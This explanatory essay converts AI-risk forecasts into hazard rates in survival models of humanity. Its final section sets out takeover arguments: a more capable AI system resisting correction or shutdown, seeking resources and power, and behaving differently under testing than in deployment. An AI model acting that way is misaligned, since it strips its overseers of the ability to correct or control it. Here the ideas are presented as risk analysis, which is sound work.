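# How Advanced AI Changes the Hazard Rates in Models of Humanity's Long-Run Survival

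## Survival models, hazard rates and the figures used before AI was considered

A survival model of civilisation estimates how long humanity is likely to last from the chance that a catastrophe ends it in any given year. Actuaries apply the same mathematics to people, and engineers to machine parts. Economists use these models in climate policy, because the benefits of cutting emissions depend on people being alive to enjoy them, and philosophers use them to ask how much weight the far future should carry. Two of the figures people still quote come from work unrelated to artificial intelligence. Advanced AI complicates these models because it may add a danger of its own and may also raise or lower every other danger.

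### From a hazard rate to a chance of survival

The basic quantity is the hazard rate, h(t), which is the chance of catastrophe per unit of time at time t, given that it has not happened yet. The chance that humanity ends in the year 2500 is smaller than the hazard rate for 2500, because humanity must first survive until then.

Suppose the hazard rate is 0.1 percent a year. The chance of getting through one year is 0.999, through two years 0.999 × 0.999, and through a century 0.999 multiplied by itself a hundred times, which is about 0.905. If one cuts time into ever finer slices, this product turns into an exponential:

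S(t) = e^(−H(t)), where H(t) = ∫₀ᵗ h(s) ds

Here S(t) is the probability of surviving to time t, and H(t) is the cumulative hazard, the hazard rate summed up to time t. This is the area under the hazard curve, the graph of the hazard rate against time. The probability of a catastrophe by time t is 1 − S(t), or 1 − e^(−H(t)).

A hazard rate of 0.1 percent a year for 100 years gives a cumulative hazard of H = 0.001 × 100 = 0.1, and 1 − e^(−0.1) is about 0.095, or a 9.5 percent chance of catastrophe in the century. Adding up the yearly rates gives 10 percent, which is close, but the error is large at higher rates. At 1 percent a year, H = 1 and the chance of catastrophe within the century is 63 percent, while adding the rates gives 100 percent. Conversely, a catastrophe probability p for a century corresponds to a constant yearly rate of −ln(1 − p)/100, so even odds of surviving the century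 mean a rate of about 0.69 percent a year.

Long survival puts a demanding condition on the hazard curve. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, a paper on whether economic growth can eventually bring the hazard down, state it exactly: the chance of surviving indefinitely is above zero if and only if the total area under the curve is finite. Under any constant positive rate the area grows without limit, so survival tends to zero however small the rate. At one in a million a year, humanity has a 37 percent chance of lasting a million years and less than one chance in 20,000 of lasting ten million. Nor is it enough for the hazard to fall towards zero, because it can fall too slowly. Three invented curves, all starting at 0.1 percent a year, show the difference:

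| Hazard curve | Survive 100 years | 1,000 years | 10,000 years | Indefinitely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 90.5% | 36.8% | 0.005% | 0 |
| Shrinking as 1/(1 + t/100), t in years | 93.3% | 78.7% | 63.0% | 0 |
| Halving every century | 93.0% | 86.6% | 86.6% | 86.6% |

The three curves are hard to tell apart over the first century. Almost all of the disagreement about humanity's long-run prospects is about the curve's shape after that, where nobody has any observations.

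Trammell and Aschenbrenner leave natural disasters out of their hazard rate, so surviving "indefinitely" in their sense means avoiding a man-made catastrophe until a natural one occurs.

### Which catastrophe the rate counts

A hazard rate has to be defined for a specific event. In this field, that event is usually existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects, such as irreversible disempowerment. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) separates three outcomes that the term covers. Extinction means that no humans are left alive. Irreversible collapse means that people may survive but have permanently lost the capacity to preserve or restore a viable civilisation. Permanent disempowerment means that humanity has lost its influence over where civilisation goes, along with any realistic way of regaining it,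 which could happen while people remain alive and even prosperous.

These outcomes can have very different rates. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war between one in three and even. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) suppose that one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction through nuclear winter. On that assumption and Kennedy's lower figure, the hazard for that year was about 1 in 3 for nuclear war and about 1 in 3,000 for extinction. The hazard of irreversible collapse would depend on how many such wars leave survivors who can never rebuild, and nobody has good evidence on that. Extinction is hard to bring about because, as the review *Extinction of the human species* points out, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone across all the environments people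 inhabit and leave the rest unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. Existential catastrophe includes extinction and other outcomes, so its rate can't be lower than the extinction rate, and it may be much higher.

Disempowerment is the hardest outcome to fit into a survival model, because the model needs an event with a date. Sienicki and Sienicki describe people handing over more and more decisions without any acute disaster, with the loss becoming existential only once there is no realistic way back. People living through it might well miss the year in which that happened. Two forecasters who agree about everything AI will do this century could still report different hazard rates if one counts only extinction and the other also counts disempowerment.

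### The Stern Review's 0.1 percent

The best-known yearly figure comes from the *Stern Review* (2007), the report on the economics of climate change that Nicholas Stern led for the British government. The review had to decide how much weight to give benefits a century away. Stern discounted the wellbeing of later generations only because they might never exist. He rejected discounting it simply because it comes later, as economists often do. His formula weights wellbeing at time t by e^(−δt), which he interprets as the probability that humanity still exists at that time. Under this interpretation δ, which economists call the pure time discount rate, is a constant hazard rate.

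He chose the value of δ by considering the chance of extinction that each candidate implied. A rate of 1.5 percent a year means a 78 percent chance of extinction within a century, which he found implausible. A rate of 0.1 percent means a 9.5 percent chance. He said even this "seems high", since it would be remarkable for humanity to have lasted so long at that rate. He used it anyway. An overestimate did little harm to his argument, because a higher δ reduces the value placed on the future benefits of cutting emissions. If the case for action holds at 0.1 percent, it is stronger at a lower rate.

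The figure is less well supported as an estimate of the hazard itself, because Stern did not reach it by adding up individual dangers. It is also somewhat unclear which event the figure covers. His main example is a devastating meteorite, but he also mentions "partial extinction", such as a nuclear war or a disease that kills a significant fraction of the world's population.

The economist Yew-Kwang Ng agrees with Stern that the chance of extinction is the only good reason to discount future wellbeing. But in *Consumption tradeoff vs. catastrophes avoidance*, Ng (2010) calls Stern's rate of 0.1 percent a year "VERY excessive" and thinks it should be at least ten times smaller. At that rate, humanity would have a 37 percent chance of lasting another thousand years and a 0.7 percent chance of lasting five thousand. Ng compares these odds with the past. By his count, *Homo sapiens* has existed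 for roughly half a million years. Vertebrate species typically last two to four million years, and widespread generalists like humans usually last longer. He counts only true extinction, so a nuclear war from which humanity recovered would not qualify.

The fossil record is good evidence about natural dangers but much weaker evidence about man-made ones, and Ng concedes that modern technology may have raised the probability of extinction. He replies that people will very likely manage to deal with global warming, at least imperfectly, unless they cling to business as usual. That is a judgement about future policy, and half a million years of fossils can't support it. Ng still kept to the lower figure, and *Global Extinction and Animal Welfare* (Ng, 2018) again puts the rate below 0.01 percent a year.

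For AI, Ng's choice of number matters less than his point that some hazards depend on what people do about them. Discounting treats the hazard as fixed from outside, like the chance of a meteorite. Ng gives the example of a house in bushfire country, where a greater danger of fire makes the owner less willing to pay for interior decoration and more willing to pay for clearing the brush.

*Extinction risk and longtermism*, an Effective Altruism Forum post replying to the philosopher David Thorstad, mainly objects to the assumption that the extinction rate stays the same. The post accepts as reasonably plausible the barely 90 percent chance of surviving the century that an annual rate of 0.1 percent implies, but objects to the longer-run implications, such as less than one chance in 22,000 of lasting 10,000 years. Ng would fix this by lowering the rate. The assumption of a constant rate matters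 more, since even Ng's 0.01 percent leaves humanity less than one chance in 20,000 of lasting 100,000 years if it never falls.

### What 200,000 years of survival can establish

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues estimated the background rate, the hazard from natural causes such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. Nobody can observe this rate directly because humanity has never gone extinct, and a list of known dangers might be incomplete. So they based their estimate on how long humans have already survived, which reflects all natural dangers, known or not.

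They assume a constant extinction rate μ, so the probability of lasting at least t years is e^(−μt). They then look for rates that would make the actual track record very improbable. If μ were 1 in 14,000 a year, humans would have had about one chance in a million of lasting 200,000 years, so the true natural rate is almost certainly lower than that. If μ were 1 in 87,000, the chance would have been one in ten, and so a lower rate is likely but far less certain. The authors compare each rate with an almost negligible one (one in a hundred million a year), under which survival was nearly guaranteed. The result depends on where they start the clock:

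| Track record | Starting point | Yearly rate that makes the record a 1-in-10 event | Yearly rate that makes it a 1-in-a-million event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 years | Modern human fossils, Ethiopia | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| 315,000 years | Older fossil, Morocco | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| 2 million years | Emergence of the genus *Homo* | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

These figures are upper bounds, and the true rate could be far lower. The figure of 1 in 870,000 also depends on a stronger assumption than the others, because it treats the survival of the whole genus as evidence about one species.

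Survivorship bias could make humanity's long record misleading. Only a species that has lasted long enough to develop science can study its own past, so perhaps any such species would find a long record, even if the danger had been great. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this with models of how long it takes to become a scientific observer. If that step can happen by chance at any time, the bias stays small and the bounds move by less than a factor of two, because where extinction is frequent, the few species that develop science must do so quickly and would have short records. With a hazard of 1 in 1,000 a year and science normally taking a million years to appear, the typical species that developed science would be only about a thousand years old.

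The bounds fail if science requires a fixed period of nearly 200,000 years, with little or no chance of arriving earlier. The paper considers this implausible, citing artwork and advanced tools in parts of Africa 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before modern behaviour became widespread in Europe and Western Asia. The bounds also agree with evidence less affected by the bias. Fossil estimates for mammals run up to about 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, and the typical human-like species lasted somewhere between 620,000 and 970,000 years. Volcanoes are harder to reconcile with the bounds, since one estimate has very large eruptions recurring every 17,000 years, nearly as often as the loosest bound allows for extinctions. But communities in South Africa thrived through the worst eruption of the past two million years, some 74,000 years ago, so an eruption on that scale evidently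 need not cause extinction.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues state that their bounds cover only risks that have stayed constant or declined over human history, which excludes dangers such as nuclear weapons, biotechnology and artificial general intelligence. Humanity's survival record also reveals little about recent decades, because if the hazard rate varies, the method limits only its average over the whole period. A man-made hazard of 1 percent a year since 1945 would add about 0.8 to humanity's cumulative hazard, while the 1-in-14,000 bound allows a total of 13.8 over 200,000 years. Even at that rate, humanity would have had about a 45 percent chance of surviving those eight decades, so its survival would not be very surprising.

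Stern's hazard rate of 0.1 percent a year is 14 times the most cautious upper bound on the natural extinction rate and 870 times the tightest one. Anyone who treats it as a real extinction rate must therefore attribute at least nine tenths of it to human activity. Ng's 0.01 percent is also above the most cautious bound. The 1962 figure of 1 in 3,000 is more than four times that bound, though it rests on Kennedy's guess and on a supposition about nuclear winter. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that human-caused extinction risks are probably greater than natural ones, but they admit that this part of their case is far more speculative.

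### State risk, transition risk and the time of perils

New technology also changes the shape of the hazard curve. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished state risks from step risks, also called transition risks. The EA Forum entry *State vs. step risk* explains that a state risk accrues for as long as the world stays in a given condition. For example, without any effort at deflection, an asteroid of a certain size is more likely to strike by 2030 than by 2029. A step risk comes from moving from one technological condition to the next, and the total risk generally does not depend on how long the transition takes. The entry gives AI as perhaps the clearest example of a step risk.

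In a survival model, a state risk adds its rate multiplied by the time of exposure to the cumulative hazard, while a transition risk adds a fixed amount once. Confusing the two produces large errors. Suppose, for illustration, that a transition carries a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. Humanity has a 90 percent chance of getting through it, and the risk does not recur. If the same 10 percent is entered as a risk per century, the chance of surviving ten centuries is only 35 percent. Leaving a dangerous state sooner always helps, other things being equal, but there is no general presumption for or against delaying a transition. According to *Superintelligence 27*, an online discussion of Bostrom's book, he judges the state risks of the world before advanced AI to be low compared with the transition risk from AI, which is a large part of why he regards fast progress in computer hardware as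 mostly undesirable.

The distinction becomes less clear if dangerous transitions keep occurring. Trammell and Aschenbrenner discuss a "Russian roulette" model from the economist Charles Jones, in which each technological experiment carries its own chance of disaster. A civilisation that keeps running equally risky experiments at a steady pace faces a constant hazard rate.

The alternative is the time of perils hypothesis, which holds that risk is high now and will fall to a very low level if humanity survives a limited period. Trammell and Aschenbrenner credit its famous expression to the astronomer Carl Sagan, and name the philosopher Derek Parfit among those who brought out what it means for people who care about the long-term future. The claims about present and later risk could each be false on their own, and long-run survival depends mostly on the later risk. Suppose the hazard is 0.1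 percent a year for 300 years and then drops to 1 in 870,000 a year. Humanity has a 74 percent chance of surviving the first 300 years and a 66 percent chance of also lasting 100,000 years beyond them. If the hazard drops only to Ng's 0.01 percent a year, the 66 percent chance falls to about 1 in 30,000. Thorstad has complained that people mostly assert the hypothesis without much defence. Trammell and Aschenbrenner, who offer a defence, accept that as a description of the debate so far.

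AI enters such a model in three places. The AI transition is the period in which AI goes from assisting human experts to outperforming them at virtually all cognitive work. If it ends at time T, the cumulative hazard up to some later time t is

H(t) = H_AI + ∫₀ᵀ h_other(s) ds + r × (t − T)

H_AI is the one-time hazard that the transition itself adds, and it underlies expert estimates of AI risk. The rate h_other covers all other causes, such as war, engineered disease and natural disasters, and AI could raise or lower it during the transition. The last term contains r, the residual hazard, which is the yearly rate from all causes once humanity has survived the transition. The formula holds r constant for simplicity. *Extinction risk and longtermism* suggests that r might become very small if a benign superintelligent system with a permanent advantage over all competitors neutralised the other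 existential risks as well. The post accepts Thorstad's condition, though, that it isn't enough to remove some of the risks while others persist, or to suppress them only temporarily.

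## Turning forecasts about AI into a hazard rate

Forecasters usually give the chance of a catastrophe by some date, such as 10 percent by 2100. That fixes one point on the survival curve and leaves open when in those decades the danger falls. Forecasts for two dates narrow it down. If P₁ is the probability of catastrophe by an earlier date t₁, and P₂ the probability by a later date t₂, the average hazard rate between them is

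−ln[(1 − P₂) / (1 − P₁)] / (t₂ − t₁)

The fraction in square brackets is the chance of reaching the later date for a civilisation that has already reached the earlier one.

*The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy 2024) makes this kind of conversion for engineered pandemics. Experts in a forecasting tournament estimated the chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1 percent of humanity within a five-year period. Their median estimates were 1.22 percent by 2030, 8 percent by 2050 and 10.25 percent by 2100. Clancy calculates that these imply an annual risk of 0.18 percent until 2030, 0.35 percent from then until 2050 and 0.05 percent afterwards. The cumulative probability can't fall as the date gets later, but the hazard rate rises and then falls by a factor of seven. Clancy calls this weak evidence for a time of perils, since most of the changes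 are small compared with the disagreement among forecasters and only 14 of the experts worked on biosecurity.

### Separating the date of the transition from its danger

A forecast of AI catastrophe by 2100 combines a belief about when the AI transition will come with a belief about how likely it is to go badly. One person might forecast 10 percent because they expect a fairly safe transition soon, and another because they expect a dangerous one that may not arrive this century. Their hazard curves would look quite different, so it helps to estimate the timing and the danger separately before combining them.

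Let F(t) be the probability that the transition has come by time t, and q the chance that it ends in catastrophe. Suppose that the transition is brief, that q is the same whenever it comes, and that nothing else threatens humanity. The chance of catastrophe by time t is then qF(t), and the hazard rate is

h(t) = q f(t) / [1 − qF(t)]

where f(t) is the speed at which F(t) is rising. The denominator is the chance of having survived so far.

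As an example, let the transition arrive at a constant rate a of 10 percent a year for as long as it has not happened, and let q be 10 percent. Then F(t) = 1 − e^(−at), and the formula becomes

h(t) = aq·e^(−at) / [1 − q(1 − e^(−at))]

In the last column of the table, the same 10 percent applies to every century instead, which means a constant hazard of about 0.105 percent a year.

| Years from now | Chance the transition has come | Hazard rate per year | Survival | Survival if 10% recurs every century |
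|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 63% | 0.39% | 93.7% | 99.0% |
| 25 | 92% | 0.09% | 90.8% | 97.4% |
| 50 | 99.3% | 0.007% | 90.1% | 94.9% |
| 100 | almost 100% | almost 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | almost 0 | 90% | 35% |

Both versions give a 10 percent chance of catastrophe in the first century, so a single forecast for a hundred years ahead can't distinguish them. The even spread understates the danger of the first decade by a factor of six and keeps adding risk long after the transition is over. Changing the parameter a moves the danger earlier or later, but only q affects the level where the probability of survival settles.

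The hazard rate in this example falls because the transition has probably already happened by the later years, not because the world becomes safer. If people in year 50 found that it had not happened, they would still face a hazard of 1 percent a year. The curve describes what somebody should expect today, without knowing when the transition will happen.

A constant arrival rate also implies that the transition is more likely this year than in any later year, which few forecasters believe. Surveys give only a few points on F(t), so analysts have to estimate the rest of the curve. In the AI Impacts surveys, each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) describes how to fit a continuous distribution to each person's answers and then combine the distributions. Both steps require judgement calls. These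 choices affect the hazard rate more than the headline date, because the rate depends on the slope of the curve. Two fits can give the same probability of arrival by 2050 but quite different hazard rates in 2030.

### What forecasters have said

The philosopher Toby Ord published the best-known individual estimates in *The Precipice* (2020). He put the chance of existential catastrophe over the next century at 1 in 6, with 1 in 10 from unaligned AI. These are his considered judgements, not model outputs. As constant annual rates, they are 0.18 percent overall and 0.105 percent from AI. As an illustration, and not Ord's own view, if the AI part is a one-time transition risk and all the other risks recur every century, humanity has about a 42 percent chance of lasting 1,000 years. If the whole 1 in 6 recurs, the chance is 16 percent.

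In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to Clancy, about 170 people took part. Half were subject experts and half were superforecasters, people with a proven record in short-term forecasting contests. They forecast alone, then debated within their own group, then in mixed groups, and could revise their forecasts at each stage. Their forecasts did not converge, despite many hours of debate. Excluding seven people who answered exactly zero, estimates of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 ranged from about one in a million at the 5th percentile to 37 percent at the 95th.

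The Forecasting Research Institute followed this up in April and May 2023 by bringing together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics. Its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* gives the median chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 as 20 percent in the worried group and 0.12 percent among the sceptics. Neither group moved much towards the other. Their forecasts were closer when the organisers asked about the chance of extinction, a major fall in population or very low reported wellbeing within the next thousand years. The worried group's median was 40 percent and the sceptics' was 30 percent.

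The groups' forecasts thus differ by a ratio of about 170 to 1 on the narrow question and 4 to 3 on the broad one. Much of their apparent disagreement over whether AI is dangerous may be about when it will become dangerous. But subtracting the first answer from the second doesn't give a hazard rate for the years after 2100, because the two questions cover different outcomes. The sceptics might expect the danger of extinction to rise after this century, or they might expect AI to make life much worse without killing everyone.

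AI Impacts has surveyed a much larger group. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 2023 survey asked researchers for the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The median of the 1,321 answers was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent. AI Impacts collected answers for its next survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The median had risen to 10 percent and the mean to 18.3 percent, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report. For this survey, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023. About 10 percent replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake.

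That question doesn't specify a date, so the answers can be used to estimate the total danger from AI but not the hazard rate in any year. The same survey's forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive can supply the timing, but they differ widely. Respondents gave a 50 percent chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2042. When AI Impacts asked instead when every occupation could be automated, the 50 percent date was 2098. With q at 10 percent and a constant arrival rate, the first date implies a starting hazard of about 0.39 percent a year and the second about 0.09 percent. The chance of catastrophe by the end of 2050 is about 6 percent using the first date and 2 percent using the second.

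The most recent large set of forecasts comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys in waves. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Institute asked the panel to estimate the chance of an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10 percent of the people alive at the start of a five-year period die by its end. The Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the experts' medians under two scenarios for 2030: a slow one, in which AI is only a capable assistant to human workers, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

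| AI progress by 2030 | Chance by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Implied yearly rate, 2026–2030 | 2031–2050 | 2051–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% | 0.02% | 0.05% | 0.02% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% | 0.22% | 0.21% | 0.11% |

The yearly rates come from the formula at the start of this section, counting from mid-2026 to the end of each named year. They are rough because the median forecaster for one date may not be the median forecaster for another.

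The rapid row doesn't fit a single transition well, because about half of the cumulative hazard in these forecasts comes after 2050. If AI outperforms the best humans by 2030, the transition is largely over by then, and most of the hazard should fall around that time. Some forecasters may think a catastrophe would come long after the technology arrived. Others may be counting misuse and AI-assisted war, which would continue for as long as the systems exist. Either way, the experts seem to treat AI partly as a state risk, which a model would leave out if it entered their 10 percent as a one-time hazard.

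LEAP's evidence on when AI will arrive is less usable than it first appeared. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* originally reported that experts gave the rapid scenario a 23 percent chance by 2030 and the slow one 28 percent. The Institute later corrected this because the question had asked panellists to predict what share of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030, so the answers were expected vote shares rather than probabilities. If every panellist were certain that 23 percent would choose "rapid", the answer would be 23 percent, but the chance of a majority choosing it would be zero.

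### Errors in the conversion

Ord's book, AI Impacts' survey and LEAP's rapid scenario all include a figure of 10 percent, but it means something different in each. Treating the three figures as the same number in a model would involve at least one of three mistakes.

Treating a conditional probability as unconditional usually makes the hazard too high. The forecasting group Samotsvety (2024) published a comment from one member that shows how to avoid this error. The member put the chance of superintelligence within ten years at 40 percent, and the chance of AI causing a million deaths at 70 percent if superintelligence arrived and 20 percent if it did not. The overall chance of that many deaths is therefore 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2, or 40 percent, which corresponds to a hazard of 5 percent a year. Using the 70 percent alone would give 12 percent a year.

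LEAP's figures need the same treatment, because the 10 percent applies only if progress is rapid. If we accept the original scenario numbers and assume that the risk in the remaining middle cases is between 2 and 10 percent, the overall chance by 2100 would be between about 4 and 8 percent. Globaïa's *Faster Than Oversight*, an online collection of AI statistics, gives the 2026 panel's figure as 5 percent, which is second-hand but falls within that range.

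A forecast can also depend on conditions that aren't stated alongside the number. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) points out that Ord's 1 in 10 already allows for the serious effort he expected people to put into making AI safe. McAleese's own guess was 50 percent if superintelligence had been created in 2022, and perhaps 90 percent or more if nobody had done any alignment work. These estimates are compatible because they rest on different assumptions. McAleese's are values of q, while Ord's also includes the chance that the technology never arrives this century. If that chance were one half, his 10 percent overall would mean a q of 20 percent.

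The second mistake is to add up the probabilities of catastrophes that compete to happen first. Suppose AI alone would give a 50 percent chance of extinction in a century, and engineered disease alone would also give 50 percent. The combined chance is 75 percent, because both would have struck in a quarter of cases, and adding the probabilities counts those cases twice. If both hazards are constant, each cause comes first 37.5 percent of the time. So a forecaster might report 50 percent for AI, the chance if nothing else intervened, or 37.5 percent, the chance that AI causes the extinction. Figures of the second kind can be added directly, but those of the first kind must be converted to hazard rates, which can be added when the causes don't overlap.

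At Ord's level of risk, the choice between subtracting probabilities and subtracting cumulative hazards hardly matters. Subtracting 1 in 10 from 1 in 6 leaves 6.7 percent for everything else, while subtracting cumulative hazards gives 7.4 percent. Overlap between the causes is a bigger problem. LEAP's median expert gave 15 percent for a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 if progress is rapid, compared with the 10 percent for AI. The Forecasting Research Institute found that some panellists could hardly imagine a catastrophe in which AI played no part, while others treated the main non-AI dangers as separate. A pandemic that terrorists engineer with help from an AI system could go under H_AI or h_other, the rate for all other causes. A model that takes its AI estimate from one group and its estimate for other causes from the other may count that pandemic twice or leave it out.

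Mixing extinction with disempowerment is the hardest mistake to repair afterwards. AI Impacts' question covers both, and its median can't be separated into the two. The 2023 collaboration defined existential catastrophe much more narrowly, as either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people or a world economy below $1 trillion a year. AI Impacts' respondents could count an outcome in which AI systems took control, kept the economy growing and left a few million people alive, but the Institute's participants could not. The threshold matters even among outcomes that involve mass death. The worried group gave 20 percent for existential catastrophe on the narrow definition but 32 percent for more than 60 percent of humanity dying within five years. The sceptics gave 0.12 percent and 1 percent.

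The model's purpose determines which outcome it should include. Stern's discount rate represents the chance that future people will not exist, so disempowerment that leaves billions alive should not raise it. An estimate of how long humanity will keep control of its future has to include disempowerment. LEAP's catastrophe doesn't directly suit either purpose, because civilisation could lose a tenth of its people, recover and suffer another such loss. To convert its rate into an extinction rate, one has to multiply by the chance that such a disaster leads to extinction, and there is little evidence for estimating that chance.

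### How accurate such forecasters have been

Nobody can score a forecast of extinction, and the questions about 2100 will stay open for decades, so the evidence on accuracy has to come from nearer predictions, mostly about how fast AI develops. Clancy regards the 2022 tournament as the best available source for the risks of engineered disease, because its participants had expertise or a forecasting record and had reasons to try hard. But the prizes for accuracy covered questions resolving in 2024 and 2030. For some questions, the organisers also rewarded participants for predicting each other's answers, which they could do well even if those answers were wrong. Superforecasters' records also come from questions that resolve fairly soon.

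AI Impacts' surveys allow a partial check on researchers' forecasts. Portfolio reports that respondents gave even odds of machines outdoing humans at every task by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by 2059 in 2022, by 2047 in 2023 and by 2042 in the latest round. If researchers had been forecasting well, news about AI should have pushed the date later about as often as earlier. Instead it moved earlier every time, by 19 years in total, which suggests that they kept underestimating progress. But different people answered each time, so the shift may partly reflect who was asked. The largest jump came in 2023, when the survey drew on six publication venues instead of two, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods.

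The 56-year gap between the latest survey's two arrival dates is harder to justify. Machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people could also do every job, so full automation of occupations should be possible by the time such machines exist. The two dates therefore can't both be right. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review of the field, lists such framing effects among the well-documented weaknesses of expert surveys, along with the selection of people who are optimistic about what AI can achieve.

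Selection can also work in the other direction, because people who worry about AI may be more willing to answer a survey about it, and nine in ten of those invited to the latest round did not reply. Researchers at the leading AI companies, however, are probably underrepresented, since those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts draws on. In an extreme case, attendees at a public event on AI risk at Harvard answered an adapted version of AI Impacts' question, and their mean answer before the event was 50.5 percent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the gap with AI Impacts' survey partly to self-selection. The organisers had also added the word "unimpeded" to the question, which may have made it conditional.

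If researchers have been expecting AI too late, the correction to a survival model is to raise the arrival rate a, which brings the hazard forward. This doesn't change q, the probability that the transition ends in catastrophe, which determines the level at which survival settles. Even a forecaster who had predicted every advance in AI since 2016 would have no track record in estimating q.

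## Why the arrival of advanced AI might be an unusually dangerous period

Arguments for a high or low q, the chance that the AI transition ends in catastrophe, therefore have to rest on how the transition would go. People who expect it to be unusually dangerous mostly give four reasons: humanity may get only one attempt at controlling systems more capable than itself, AI may lead to many dangerous inventions within a few years, competition encourages developers to rush, and institutions adapt slowly. Some of these factors would raise the total hazard of the transition, while others might only concentrate it into a shorter period, which raises the hazard rate for a while without changing the overall chance of catastrophe.

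### One attempt at control

Engineers usually make a technology safe by watching it fail and correcting the fault. That may not work for advanced AI if three things are true:

1. An AI system more capable than people could prevent them from correcting it or switching it off.
2. At least some systems of this kind will pursue goals that conflict with human interests.
3. Developers can test their methods of control only on weaker systems, which may behave differently.

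Humanity might not recover from the first serious failure of an advanced AI system, so the hazard rate would jump when the first such system arrived. If a new aircraft design has a 10 percent chance of a fatal flaw, the flaw may destroy one aircraft, and engineers will make the next design safer. A method of controlling AI with the same chance of failing would add the full 10 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe, because nobody could improve the method after it failed.

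The usual argument for expecting conflicting goals rests on two of Bostrom's theses, as Kasirzadeh (2024) explains in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. The orthogonality thesis holds that a highly intelligent system could have almost any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that very different goals call for similar steps, such as gaining resources and avoiding being switched off. In an example credited to the computer scientist Marvin Minsky, an AI system told to prove a mathematical conjecture takes over the Earth's resources to build more computers.

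Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, accepts a weaker version of this argument in *The Adolescence of Technology*, published on 26 January 2026 (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*). He imagines a country of 50 million people, all far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner and thinking at least ten times faster than everyone else. He believes such a country would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to, and that AI systems could soon be in a comparable position. But he doesn't think training inevitably makes them seek power. He thinks that claim assumes a model single-mindedly pursues one narrow goal, whereas Anthropic's researchers find a wide range of humanlike traits in models. He worries instead that models are unpredictable, and that dangerous behaviour may not show up in tests because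 models behave differently in different circumstances. A critic in *On the Adolescence of Technology*, an online discussion of the essay, replies that single-mindedness is a carefully argued conclusion about very capable systems rather than a hidden assumption, and that a system could have complicated goals and still pursue them ruthlessly.

The three premises leave out how much developers can learn before they build such a system. AI has improved in steps, and weaker systems make mistakes that people can recover from. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, because studying the models of that time was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models are informative enough that one or two extra years of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. If he's right, developers can practise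 on weaker systems, and the danger depends on how well the lessons carry over to more capable ones, which nobody can test yet.

### A century of inventions in a few years

AI could also make the period dangerous by speeding up research in every field. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI able to do research could produce a century of technological progress in a few years. Their premise is that the total research effort of AI systems could grow far faster than the number of human researchers does. A century of progress would bring many challenges that humanity could handle badly, such as new weapons of mass destruction and dictatorships that AI makes harder to overthrow. These would arrive in quick succession, leaving people less time to deliberate and reach agreements about each one. The hazard rate would be unusually high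 in those years even if every AI system did what its developers intended.

Squeezing the same inventions into less time raises the annual hazard rate but does not by itself raise the total risk. Suppose that a century of inventions normally carries a cumulative hazard of 0.1, or 0.1 percent a year. If the same inventions arrive within ten years, the rate is 1 percent a year, but the chance of catastrophe over the whole period is still 9.5 percent. The total risk rises only if the speed makes the inventions harder to deal with, for example because governments can't attend to everything at once.

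In a hypothetical case, twenty dangerous inventions arrive one after another, governments can work on only one at a time, and each invention adds 0.05 percent a year to the hazard rate until governments make it safe. Each year in which two inventions remain unsafe counts as two years of exposure.

| What speeds up | A new danger every | Time to make each one safe | Total exposure | Chance of catastrophe |
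|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 years | 4 years | 80 years | 3.9% |
| Invention only | 6 months | 4 years | 745 years | 31% |
| Invention and response | 6 months | 5 months | 8 years | 0.4% |

If only invention speeds up, the danger also outlasts the burst of progress, since governments need 80 years to clear the backlog. If governments' response speeds up tenfold as well, the world ends up safer than with no acceleration. So the argument depends on AI speeding up invention more than it speeds up the response. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that people can't always leave these problems to later AI systems, because some decisions will have to be made before those systems are available.

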